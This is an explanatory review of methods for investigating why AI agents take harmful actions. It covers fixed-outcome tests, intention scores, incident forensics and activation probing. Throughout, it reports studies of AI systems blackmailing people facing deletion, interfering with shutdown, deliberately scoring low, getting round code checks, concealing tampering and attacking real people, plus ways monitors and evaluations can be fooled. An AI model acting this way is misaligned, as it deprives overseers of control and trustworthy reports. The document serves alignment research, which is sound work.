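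Researchers who investigate misbehaviour by language models make similar changes. *Model Incrimination*, for example, describes forming hypotheses from a model's written reasoning and then testing them by altering its environment.

### How the test goes wrong

**The agent has several reasons.** Agent C stops booking only when both outcomes are guaranteed, so an investigator who guaranteed one at a time would conclude that it intended neither.

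With ten possible reasons, there are 1,023 combinations to try. Guaranteeing all ten outcomes together and then withdrawing one guarantee at a time takes fewer tests. If the agent starts booking again when the investigator withdraws the two-slot rule, the colleagues' loss was one of its reasons. This works only if the list leaves out anything the agent means to achieve through the loss. If the investigator also guaranteed the colleagues' agreement, Agent A would have no reason to book with or without the two-slot rule, and the investigator would not notice that it had been using the loss as a means.

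**The agent varies by chance.** Suppose Agent B books in 90 per cent of runs whatever the colleagues can do. One run with the rule and one without will then differ 18 per cent of the time. With 30 runs of each, a difference of up to about 15 percentage points could easily be chance. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 280 runs of each. The behavioural definition counts any change of policy, however small, so the investigator should decide how large a difference would count before seeing the results.

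**The agent recognises a test.** This can distort the result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is testing it, or badly because it has realised that a simulation has no real consequences. If Agent A suspects a test, it may book nothing even in the ordinary condition. If Agent B finds the two-slot rule suspicious, it may stop booking only when the rule applies, which would make it look as though it had intended the loss.

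The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But a model may suspect a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open-weight models and found that all of them represent evaluation and real use differently internally. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

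If an agent behaves differently in the test than in real use, the test may be unreliable. For example, if Agent B books rooms in 90 per cent of real weeks with interviews but only 50 per cent of ordinary test weeks, the investigator should not trust the comparison with the two-slot rule. The safest remedy is to make the change in a real setting, with a rule an office might plausibly have.

**The change affects what the agent notices or values.** This happened with the C-4 translation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes a more recent, similar case in which a model stopped writing known answers into its code once it had to record after every turn whether it was at risk of doing so. In the office, Agent B might take the two-slot rule as a sign that rooms are scarce and that it should be considerate.

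A good control uses the same announcement in both conditions. The building manager could say that the two-slot rule starts on Monday, and the investigator could ask the agent to book for either the week before or the week after. Both versions mention scarce rooms, but the rule guarantees the loss only in the week after. If Agent B stops booking in both, it is responding to the announcement rather than the guarantee.

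**The agent does not register the guarantee.** Agent A will keep booking if it has not read the rule or does not believe it. To check this, the investigator can give a separate copy of the agent the same information and ask how many slots the colleagues can book. Asking the copy that makes the bookings might alert it to the purpose of the test.

How the investigator scores the result also matters. The actions of a language-model agent are often free text, and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this text must be interpreted as an action. For the booking agents, the sensible measure is how many slots they hold at the end, whatever they say in their messages. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) gives models a fixed list of six possible actions, sets the expected answer for each condition before the run, and hides it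 from the model. This prevents the experimenter from reinterpreting an ambiguous reply afterwards.

An agent's explanation can change when its actions do not. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tried twenty changes to the instructions of language models bidding in auctions where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. The effects on what the models wrote did not correspond to the effects on what they bid. For example, telling them to be risk-averse made them talk much more about risk but moved their bids an average of $1.51 further from the best strategy. If Agent A stops mentioning its colleagues under the two-slot rule but still takes the six slots, the investigator should count it as having continued.

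### Scoring behaviour across many scenarios

Sometimes an investigator has a record of a single event and a copy of the agent, but no obvious way to guarantee the outcome for a test. For such cases, *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) compares what the agent did with the best and worst it could have done to bring the event about. This comparison requires a model of the environment that gives the probability of each result of each action.

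For any state s, let P_max be the highest probability of the event that any reasonable policy could achieve from there, P_min the lowest, and P_π the probability under the agent's own policy. The *scope of agency* is how much the agent's choices matter:

*σ(s) = P_max − P_min*

The *intention quotient* is how close the agent comes to making the event as likely as possible:

*ρ(s) = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)*

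A quotient of 1 means no policy would make the event more likely, and 0 means none would make it less likely. For a sequence of states, the method takes a weighted average of the quotients, with more weight on states where the agent had more influence.

In one example, a simulated car hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The road was slippery and a parked truck blocked the view. Over the recorded sequence, the car had an intention quotient of 0.73 but an average scope of agency of only 0.18. By that stage it could do little to cause or avoid the collision, so the high quotient was weak evidence of intent.

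The method then generates similar scenarios by varying where the road is slippery and how slippery it is, how cautious the pedestrian is, and whether the truck is there. It adds five at a time until the average scope of agency reaches 0.5 and the average quotient is either at least 0.75, which counts as evidence of intention, or at most 0.25, which counts as evidence against it. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope of agency was 0.50, so the method classified the behaviour as intentional. This took a little over five minutes on an ordinary computer.

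The researchers compared three drivers in the same situation. *Towards Responsible AI* explains how each one worked.

| Driver | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Not intentional |

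The findings fit how the researchers built the drivers. But the researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and they suggest that a criminal case might need stricter ones than a civil case. They have not yet compared the scores with people's judgements.

The method is less successful at telling a means from a side effect. If the event is "colleagues have two slots", agents A and B could each make it certain or avoid it entirely. Both make it certain, so both have a scope of agency of 1 and an intention quotient of 1. The scenario from the fixed-outcome test does not help, because under the two-slot rule the colleagues have two slots whatever the agent does. The scope of agency is therefore 0, and the scenario gets no weight.

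The test distinguishes the two agents only if the generated scenarios change their reasons to act. In weeks without interviews, Agent B books nothing and has a quotient of 0, while Agent A still books and has a quotient of 1. If half the generated weeks have interviews, Agent B averages 0.5 and, as with the driver that ignores the pedestrian, the test doesn't find that it intended the loss. But if nine weeks in ten have interviews, Agent B averages 0.9 and counts as intending the loss. An investigator would learn more from seeing which change lowered the quotient than from the average.

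The score also doesn't depend on what the agent believed. *Towards Responsible AI* describes a car whose camera misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. The car speeds up in every slow zone, so it would score as intending to speed there, though it is only trying to drive at the limit. The thesis defends this result by arguing that the fault is systematic and makes the car as dangerous to other people as one that speeds deliberately. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but anyone repairing it needs to know that the fault is in the camera.

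## Investigating an incident after it has happened

Most investigations start with a loss that nobody had planned to test for. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) analysed more than 183,000 AI transcripts posted on X. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system seemed to act against its users' wishes, hide what it was doing, or both. A transcript can show what the system did, but an investigator still has to work out why.

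### Mistakes, misalignment and means

*Model Incrimination*, later renamed *Model Forensics* (now also the name of the field), treats finding out why an AI system took a bad action as a research problem in its own right. The researchers' follow-up post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, calls a bad action *misalignment* if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a *mistake* if it caused harm without realising it. The distinction affects what to do next, because a filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them may be enough for a confused model, but a model that is deliberately subverting its overseers would look for a way around the filter.

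Whether the agent knew that its user would object is a separate question from whether the loss was a means to the agent's goal. Each can be answered yes or no, so the booking agents could fall into any of four groups.

| | Agent thinks its manager would approve | Agent knows its manager would object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Loss is a means** | Agent A leaves the colleagues short of slots because it thinks the manager wants them pressured | Agent A does the same after the manager has told it not to pressure anyone |
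| **Loss is a side effect** | Agent B books six rooms for interviews | Agent B books six rooms after the manager has told it to leave four slots free |

Investigators mainly use model forensics to find out whether an agent's action came from misalignment. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes a loss of human options that the agent intended from one it only foresaw as a side effect. An investigator who clears an agent of misalignment has therefore not shown that the loss was a side effect.

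The follow-up post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more ordinary explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers had planted false and damaging material about Anthropic, its developer. It seemed to be deceiving people, but it had apparently taken the material for an attempt to hijack its instructions, which it had been trained to ignore. In another, when people threatened to delete Claude Opus 4.1, it blackmailed them in 86 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 18 per cent when researchers removed a line asking the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

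The blackmail result seems to be due in large part to the prompt, so it is weak evidence of a general drive to survive. But blackmail works by leaving the victim with no acceptable alternative, so the victim's loss of options was a means to the agent's goal, whatever led the agent to blackmail.

### Form hypotheses, then test them

*Model Incrimination* describes a two-step protocol for finding out why a model acted as it did. Investigators first form hypotheses by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. They then change the prompt or the environment to test what each hypothesis predicts. Nobody can look up the model's true reason, so the researchers rely on independent experiments that point to the same answer. *Research agenda interpretive debate* proposes a similar standard, in which a claim about motive is warranted if it has survived organised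 attempts to defeat it.

The researchers practised on six environments in which AI agents do something concerning. One is a coding task that a model can finish by taking a forbidden shortcut, and another is a maths test on which a model may deliberately do badly. Related posts describe models that report a company's wrongdoing, conceal that an earlier copy of the model tampered with a test, or read a number they are supposed to guess.

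In the coding task, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its work. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model was supposed to fix the errors, but in 13 per cent of runs it found a way around the check. Its reasoning often included remarks about how much work the errors would be. The investigators tested three predictions:

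- If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors. It did.
- If it mistakenly thought that the errors should stay, it should sometimes give that answer when asked about the situation as an outsider. It never did.
- If it knew that the user would object, it should try to hide the shortcut. The investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after a shortcut.

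They concluded that the model was disposed to avoid effort, but they had no substantial evidence that it knew it was going against the user's wishes. The last prediction is the weakest of the three, because the model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to take shortcuts but not to hide them.

The user's loss was probably still a means to the model's goal. The check gave the user a chance to stop faulty code, and the model got its work saved by taking that chance away. If somebody else had already switched off the check, the model would have had no reason to get around it.

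Other cases have several causes. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors and gave it access to files showing that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model disclosed this in 65 per cent of runs. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane. Removing only the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35 per cent, and also removing the legal and financial reasons for disclosure lowered it to about 3 per cent.

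Whether the model disclosed the problem also depended on the recipient. It told the company's board in 88 per cent of runs, a regulator in 23 per cent and landlords in 11 per cent. A model motivated only by ethics would have had more reason to tell the regulator, so the recipient's financial stake seems to have been part of its reason for disclosing. Removing a different motive had a larger effect than removing the one the model mentioned most often.

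The follow-up post warns of three common errors in such experiments:

- **Factors interact.** Changing the country in the surveillance case had no effect by itself, but lowered the rate from 18 to 13 per cent once other motives were gone. As with Agent C, testing one factor at a time would have missed it.
- **The change is incomplete.** An investigator might delete one file about surveillance but leave another that implies the same thing.
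- **The change affects something else.** A reworded instruction can remove a motive and also make the task clearer.

A failed prediction is also hard to interpret, because the experiment may have been badly designed. The post suggests concluding little from one unless there is good reason to think the experiment would have detected the motive.

All of this requires that investigators can recreate the incident. At a minimum, they need the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. In the office, they would also need the calendar and booking rules as they stood that day. If the agent used live services, a language model may have to simulate their responses.

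### Environments that separate motives

An artificial test can produce bad behaviour from which investigators learn little about the model. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya draw five principles from building more than 20 environments. The behaviour should have several plausible causes and should not be an obvious result of the model's training. The instructions should have one clear meaning. Nothing in the environment should hint that the model ought to misbehave, and the situation should be realistic.

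The main example is a maths test in which DeepSeek R1 read that it would not be deployed, and would have to unlearn some of its abilities, if it scored above 50 per cent. It scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs, though it could answer nearly everything correctly. The model appeared to be protecting itself, but in its reasoning it repeatedly quoted a line in which the user wanted to find out whether it could be deployed, and it inferred that the user wanted a low score. Two separate clarifications of the user's intent cut the low scores to 6.5 and 4.2 per cent of runs, close to the rate of ordinary errors. For OpenAI's o3, clearer instructions cut them from 31.6 per cent to zero.

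To show whether a loss is a means or a side effect, an environment also needs to include a way to succeed without causing the loss. For example, free rooms in another building would stop Agent B from booking but not Agent A.

### How surroundings change behaviour

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea on a much larger scale at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers built 11 environments in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant selects which messages a chief executive should see, and can leave out one that recommends discontinuing the AI. The executive would then lose an option without knowing it.

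The researchers varied 12 factors independently and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six were *strategic*, meaning they affected whether misbehaving would make sense for an agent with goals of its own. These included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions not to misbehave.

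They estimated the effect of each factor from

*odds of misbehaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)*

where b is the starting point for a given model and environment and each c is the contribution of one factor. Each factor therefore multiplies the odds. A factor that multiplies them by 1.5 raises a rate of 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that strategic and non-strategic factors each explained about half of the changes in behaviour, though the strategic share ranged from about 30 to 70 per cent across individual models. A stated goal and a goal that conflicted with people's each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. Instructions to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, or to consult people when unsure, also had large effects. More capable models were not more strategic overall, but there was some evidence that they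 responded more to goal conflicts.

The even split depends on which factors the researchers included. It is also unclear why a goal conflict has the effect it does. The model may be pursuing its own goal against people, or the conflict may just draw the model's attention to the opportunity.

The factor closest to the question of means and side effects is whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. A model that hides a message to prevent its own replacement has less reason to do so if hiding it would change nothing. The fixed-outcome test works in a similar way, making an action pointless by guaranteeing its result whether or not the model acts. This factor was not among the four with the largest effects, which suggests that the models were often not calculating what their misbehaviour would achieve. A few could still have been doing so, because the effects were averaged over 23 models.

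Järviniemi and colleagues also describe an error that is easy to make when misbehaviour is rare. Their first environments typically produced none, so they adjusted them until some appeared. Suppose an investigator takes a scenario that includes a threat to the model, adjusts it until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The rate would probably have fallen after almost any change, because the investigator had selected the version that produced the most misbehaviour. To limit this problem, the team tested their adjustments on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models.

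*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) compared the conditions under which seven open-weight models broke rules. The models broke rules more often when the prompt supplied a reason or an authorisation, and when the permitted way of doing the task had permanently failed. Statements about how much was at stake had mixed effects. An agent's rate of misbehaviour therefore means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

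### Why some models resisted an instruction to stop

Palisade Research reported that some language models working through maths problems interfered with an instruction that would have stopped them before they finished. This looked like a drive for self-preservation. A team at Google DeepMind, including Rajamanoharan and Nanda, investigated the behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version of the scenario 1,000 times.

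| What the model knew or had to do | Complied immediately |
| --- | --- |
| It had no advance warning about stopping | 7% |
| It had to allow itself to be stopped | 84% |
| Allowing this took priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| It had to stop only after handing in its answers | 100% |

Two OpenAI models also stopped resisting once the priorities were clear. The team concluded that the model had been unsure which of two instructions mattered more and had tried to finish the maths. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but thought the scenario was too confusing to provide much evidence of one.

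Critics accepted the results but disputed the interpretation. The model had recognised that an interruption would defeat its task, and had acted to prevent it. Critics had long worried about this kind of reasoning, because being switched off makes almost any goal harder to achieve. In their view, the results with clearer instructions showed only that the model gave those instructions more weight than finishing the task. It could still reason the same way in situations where nobody had thought to give an instruction.

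A member of the team replied that a model may protect its current task without wanting to preserve itself in general. If people can set a model's goals and limits in each conversation, they can tell it that accepting interruption comes first. A critic answered that each new task can give the model a fresh reason to avoid being stopped, even if it has no lasting desire to survive. They disagreed largely about how reliably instructions can override that reason. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) later found that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

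For the purposes of double effect, the critics are right about the means. A model can lack a drive for self-preservation and still intend people's loss of the ability to stop it, because intention covers the means in its plan as well as the ends. When a model interferes so that it can finish its maths, it removes that ability as a step in its plan, because the ability is an obstacle. If people had already been unable to stop it, the model would have had nothing to interfere with. Ward and colleagues' coffee-fetching robot is the same kind of case.

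In the last row of the table, the model always stopped when it had already handed in its answers. This is evidence against a drive to survive. It also suggests that the earlier resistance was for the sake of the task, as one would expect if people's loss of control was a means of completing it.

But not all of the 93 per cent of runs without immediate compliance were intended reductions. The team counted anything except complying immediately, including trying to hand in the answers early, which takes no option away from anyone. The model also wondered whether the message was part of a puzzle in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without advance warning and in 89 per cent of the smaller number with it. If it believed that nobody was trying to stop it, then as it understood the situation, it was not removing anyone's option.

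### Written reasoning as evidence

If Agent A writes "with two slots left, they will have to accept", an investigator has a good hypothesis and an easy way to test it. Written reasoning is harder to use when it contains an innocent explanation or doesn't mention the loss of options.

In July 2026, during a test of its cyber skills at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. It described the maintainer of the software it was targeting as a simulated character. If it believed this, it did not think it was harming anyone.

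Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that explanation. They restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, which they edited to include evidence that the maintainer was real. They simulated all responses so that nobody could be harmed. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the test. After 16 edits, it still continued in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

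The model carried on in circumstances where it would have denied that the maintainer was simulated, so that belief doesn't seem to explain what it did. Bennett and Anscombe looked for this connection between belief and intention. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model may have judged the situation differently while working than when asked directly.

Järviniemi, Souly and their colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's reasoning about the maintainer, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured completing tasks, though they had no training records to check. A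 monitor that accepted the model's justification could have let the attack go ahead.

The absence of explicit reasoning about harm is also not good evidence that a model was unaware of it. Among the models that continued the attack in these simulations, the share of attacking runs that included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11 to 57 per cent.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the October 2026 study that interrupted a model's reasoning about a grid, also examined when the model settled on a move. The researchers stopped GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose. Its eventual move had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where a choice appeared in the text, the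 preference had almost always settled before that point, by a median of 523 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time.

Much of the later reasoning may therefore justify a choice the model has already settled on. But the reasoning as a whole did influence the choice. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, and giving it the reasoning from a different decision usually redirected its choice. An investigator should pay most attention to what the model wrote before its preference settled.

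The study measured the gap between the move a model makes and the best move given what it seems to believe and value. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations and its values from its past choices. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27 on their scale, even though the estimated beliefs became less certain. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. A correct statement about a consequence is therefore not enough to show that the consequence influenced the choice. The study used one small model on one grid layout, so the figures may not apply to stronger agents.

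Models' accounts of their choices in other conversations are even less reliable. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' stated willingness to cheat with how often they cheated, and found almost no correlation (0.08). Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut in 2 of 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in all 120 coding runs. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas but cheated in 83 coding runs, although in 70 of those it openly explained the problem and asked the team to correct the test. In the number-guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking called reading the answer legitimate 80 per cent of the time when asked about its own run, but never when asked about somebody else's.

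Models that behave very differently can also give similar explanations. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 looked at the available safety evidence in 96 per cent of runs and o3 in 48 per cent, yet models at both extremes justified their decisions similarly.

The transcript is the best place to start. According to Anthropic, AI investigators that could also use tools for reading a model's activations predicted the results of prompt edits no better than those that only read the transcript. A useful next step is to delete part of the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. For example, DeepSeek R1 sometimes concealed that an earlier copy of itself had tampered with a test, and its reasoning included remarks about being the same model. Removing those remarks reduced the rate of concealment from 47 to 33 per cent, so they were only part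 of the reason.

### What people call intentional

Investigators may ask people to read a transcript and judge whether the agent caused a loss intentionally. Their answers are susceptible to the Knobe effect, as are those of fine-tuned models. In the original 2003 study, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. In this version, 82 per cent of people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

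The chairman acts for profit in both versions, and the effect on the environment is a side effect because it doesn't add to his profits. Knobe later argued that moral judgement is part of the ordinary idea of acting intentionally, not an error in applying it. Even if he is right, a rater who uses "intentionally" in its ordinary sense may not be answering the investigator's question.

Human raters are therefore likely to say that Agent B reduced its colleagues' options intentionally. To check for the effect, an investigator could show other raters a version in which the same plan happens to free six slots for the colleagues. If those raters call the gain unintentional, the first group was probably responding to the harm.

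The investigator would do better to avoid the word "intentionally". They could instead ask raters whether Agent B would take two more slots if the building opened them, or whether it would still book if its colleagues were already limited to two. Raters can answer these questions without deciding how bad the loss was, and the investigator can check their answers by running the agent again.

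## Looking for the difference inside the model

An investigator with access to the model can also examine what happens inside it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a language model works with long lists of numbers, called *activations*, between reading words and producing them. If Agent A's activations showed that it expected its colleagues to have only two slots left, that would be evidence of foresight. But Agent B expects the same thing, so the same pattern could appear in both. The difference is that this expectation gives Agent A a reason to book and has no effect on Agent B's choice.

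### Weakening the belief in the loss

Let q, from 0 to 1, be an agent's confidence that booking will leave its colleagues with two slots, and suppose we could lower q without changing the agent's other beliefs. The table shows what each agent would then expect to gain from booking. The third row is the earlier variant in which the colleagues' complaints lower the manager's payoff by 12.

| Agent | Expected utility of booking | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0 | As q falls |
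| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (uses the loss) | 10q − 1 | 9 | 4 | −1 | Less willing to book |
| B (indifferent to the loss) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | No change |
| B (regrets the loss) | 9 − 12q | −3 | 3 | 9 | More willing to book |
| C (has both reasons) | 9 + 10q | 19 | 14 | 9 | Less willing, but still books |

These predictions follow from the definitions of a means and a side effect. No published experiment appears to have tested them on a loss of options, although a few have made similar changes to other things a model represents.

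Lowering q is a gradual version of Bennett's question and can go wrong in the same way. Like the tactical bomber, Agent B might reason backwards, conclude that its bookings must have failed, and become less willing to book. The investigator would then mistake Agent B for Agent A, so they need to check that the agent still expects to get its six rooms.

If an agent doesn't change its behaviour, it may be indifferent to the loss, or the edit may not have worked. The investigator can check by questioning a separate copy, as in the fixed-outcome test, but here the copy needs the same edit. Agent C needs a further adjustment, because it books at every value of q. If its payoff from booking were 12 lower, it would expect 7 with full confidence in the loss and −3 with no confidence in it, so it would stop booking once the edit removed that confidence.

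Editing the prompt is easier than editing the activations, and the fixed-outcome experiments described earlier rely on it. But a new sentence in the prompt can make an agent suspect a test or become more considerate. Editing the activations leaves the text unchanged, and researchers can try it when nobody can guarantee the outcome.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

Researchers use several tools for this work:

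- A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict something from activations, such as whether an agent is carrying a key.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into a small number of active *features*, each with a label such as "security risks".
- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in words. Its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the original numbers.
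- *Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model is running, to strengthen or weaken a concept.
- *Activation patching* replaces some of the activations with those from a different run.

Only steering and patching change anything, so only they can directly test whether a representation affects what the model does.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering as a way to change how strongly a model believes in a concept. If that is right, steering away from "colleagues are short of slots" might lower q. However, researchers have mostly steered concepts such as truthfulness or refusal, which are much broader than an expectation about one office's calendar.

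### Representing an outcome without using it

Research on planning similarly distinguishes what a model represents from what it uses. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), a feature counts as planning only if it encodes a word the model has yet to write and influences the words leading up to it. If the feature has an effect only just before the word appears, the model is improvising. By the same standard, Agent A's representation of its colleagues' shortage should influence the booking itself, several steps before the agent proposes the manager's time, while Agent B's might influence only a later apology.

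*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied how models complete rhyming couplets, testing more than ten model sizes across the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line. But patching those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. The other models kept attending to the word they had to rhyme with. An investigator using only probes would have concluded that all the models were planning at that point.

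A feature can also affect the final result without affecting the steps toward it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examines how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an", which depends on a word they have not yet written. Boosting the features for the planned word greatly improved performance when the right answer was "an", but made almost no difference when it was "a". In another test, steering with these features often made a model write the planned word but seldom the matching "a" or "an".

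Arghal and colleagues found similar evidence in their grid-world agent, using probes to recover its goal's location and sequences of moves it was planning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* both read and edited a model's activations. A readout from the last 12 tokens of reasoning predicted how decided the model was, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on length. But steering toward a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations in those 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases at best. Adding one sentence to the reasoning was far more effective.

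The researchers point out that the model may still use the information in ways their edits did not affect. So if steering does not change an agent's bookings, that is only weak evidence that the agent is indifferent to the loss.

### Deception and harm

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked in a model's activations for signs that an agent would later deceive. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete properly because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent could admit this or make something up. They trained a detector on activations from 1,500 runs and tested it on 500 others, with each set half honest and half deceptive. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.90 even without the last seven steps before the agent revealed its choice. Detectors scored 0.51 on average after the first step of a run and 0.80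 after ten.

They then steered the runs that the detector had flagged toward honesty. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive without steering, 121 became honest, but 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. Steering along this direction therefore has some influence on the agent's choice, but it does not reliably make the agent honest.

Li and colleagues caution that their labels reflect what the agent did, not what it intended. The early signal could be an intention to deceive or something else that tends to precede deception, such as repeated failure. A detector trained the same way to predict whether an agent will take six slots would flag both Agent A and Agent B.

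The prediction about regret depends on whether an agent's view of a loss as harmful affects its choice. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), models represented the harmfulness of a request separately from their decision to refuse it. In GPT-OSS, the directions for harm and refusal had a similarity of 0.16, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements and 23 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's. The representation of harm can therefore influence judgements in some models, but an agent could also register that a loss is harmful and still go ahead.

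A model can likewise infer what people want without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 60 messages from users who wanted recognition, not feedback. The model responded appropriately to 65 per cent of them without steering and 98 per cent with it. By analogy, a booking agent might correctly infer that colleagues want to keep their options but give that wish no weight.

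### The closest experiments

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports an experiment much like the proposed one, except that the belief was about the model's own situation. The researchers weakened an early version's representations of being tested or monitored, then measured its behaviour in simulated scenarios. As a control, they steered with directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

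After the edit, the model less often mentioned being tested, which suggests that the edit worked. It also misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. The edit had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Suspecting a test therefore seems to have been part of why the model refused some requests. A belief about whether somebody is watching may be easier to isolate than a belief about how a particular plan will affect other people.

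A second experiment shows how the proposed test could mislead. A user asked the model to submit a code change that required credentials the model did not have, and it searched another program's memory for them. During the search, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening this feature reduced the searching, but so did strengthening it, so the first result does not by itself show that the risk was part of the model's reason for acting.

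The reason appears in the model's replies. With the feature weakened, the model never considered searching the memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. With the feature strengthened, it often called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the action and a negative judgement of it. Weakening the "colleagues are short of slots" feature could similarly stop an agent from thinking of the booking plan, even if the agent regretted the loss. The investigator should therefore examine what the agent does instead, as well as count its bookings.

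Reading activations without changing them may still help to establish what an agent knew and when. In another case, the model was not supposed to see certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and the model then used the answer and hid how it had got it. This is evidence that the model found the answer by accident but concealed its source deliberately.

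### Do the tools help to explain behaviour?

Karvonen and colleagues tested this with CHIVE, their automated system for investigating odd behaviour by editing prompts. Because CHIVE runs each edit and measures the result, it produces cases with known answers. For example, Gemma-3-27B made the coding error described earlier in 26 of 30 responses, and renaming the two parameters reduced that to 1.

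The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each came from a hypothesis that the system had selected as worth testing. After removing vague explanations, results that did not recur and edits that changed several things at once, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

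Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In separate runs, it could also query one of three tools up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other predictors. The scores below are on the same scale as those of Li and colleagues' detector.

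| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

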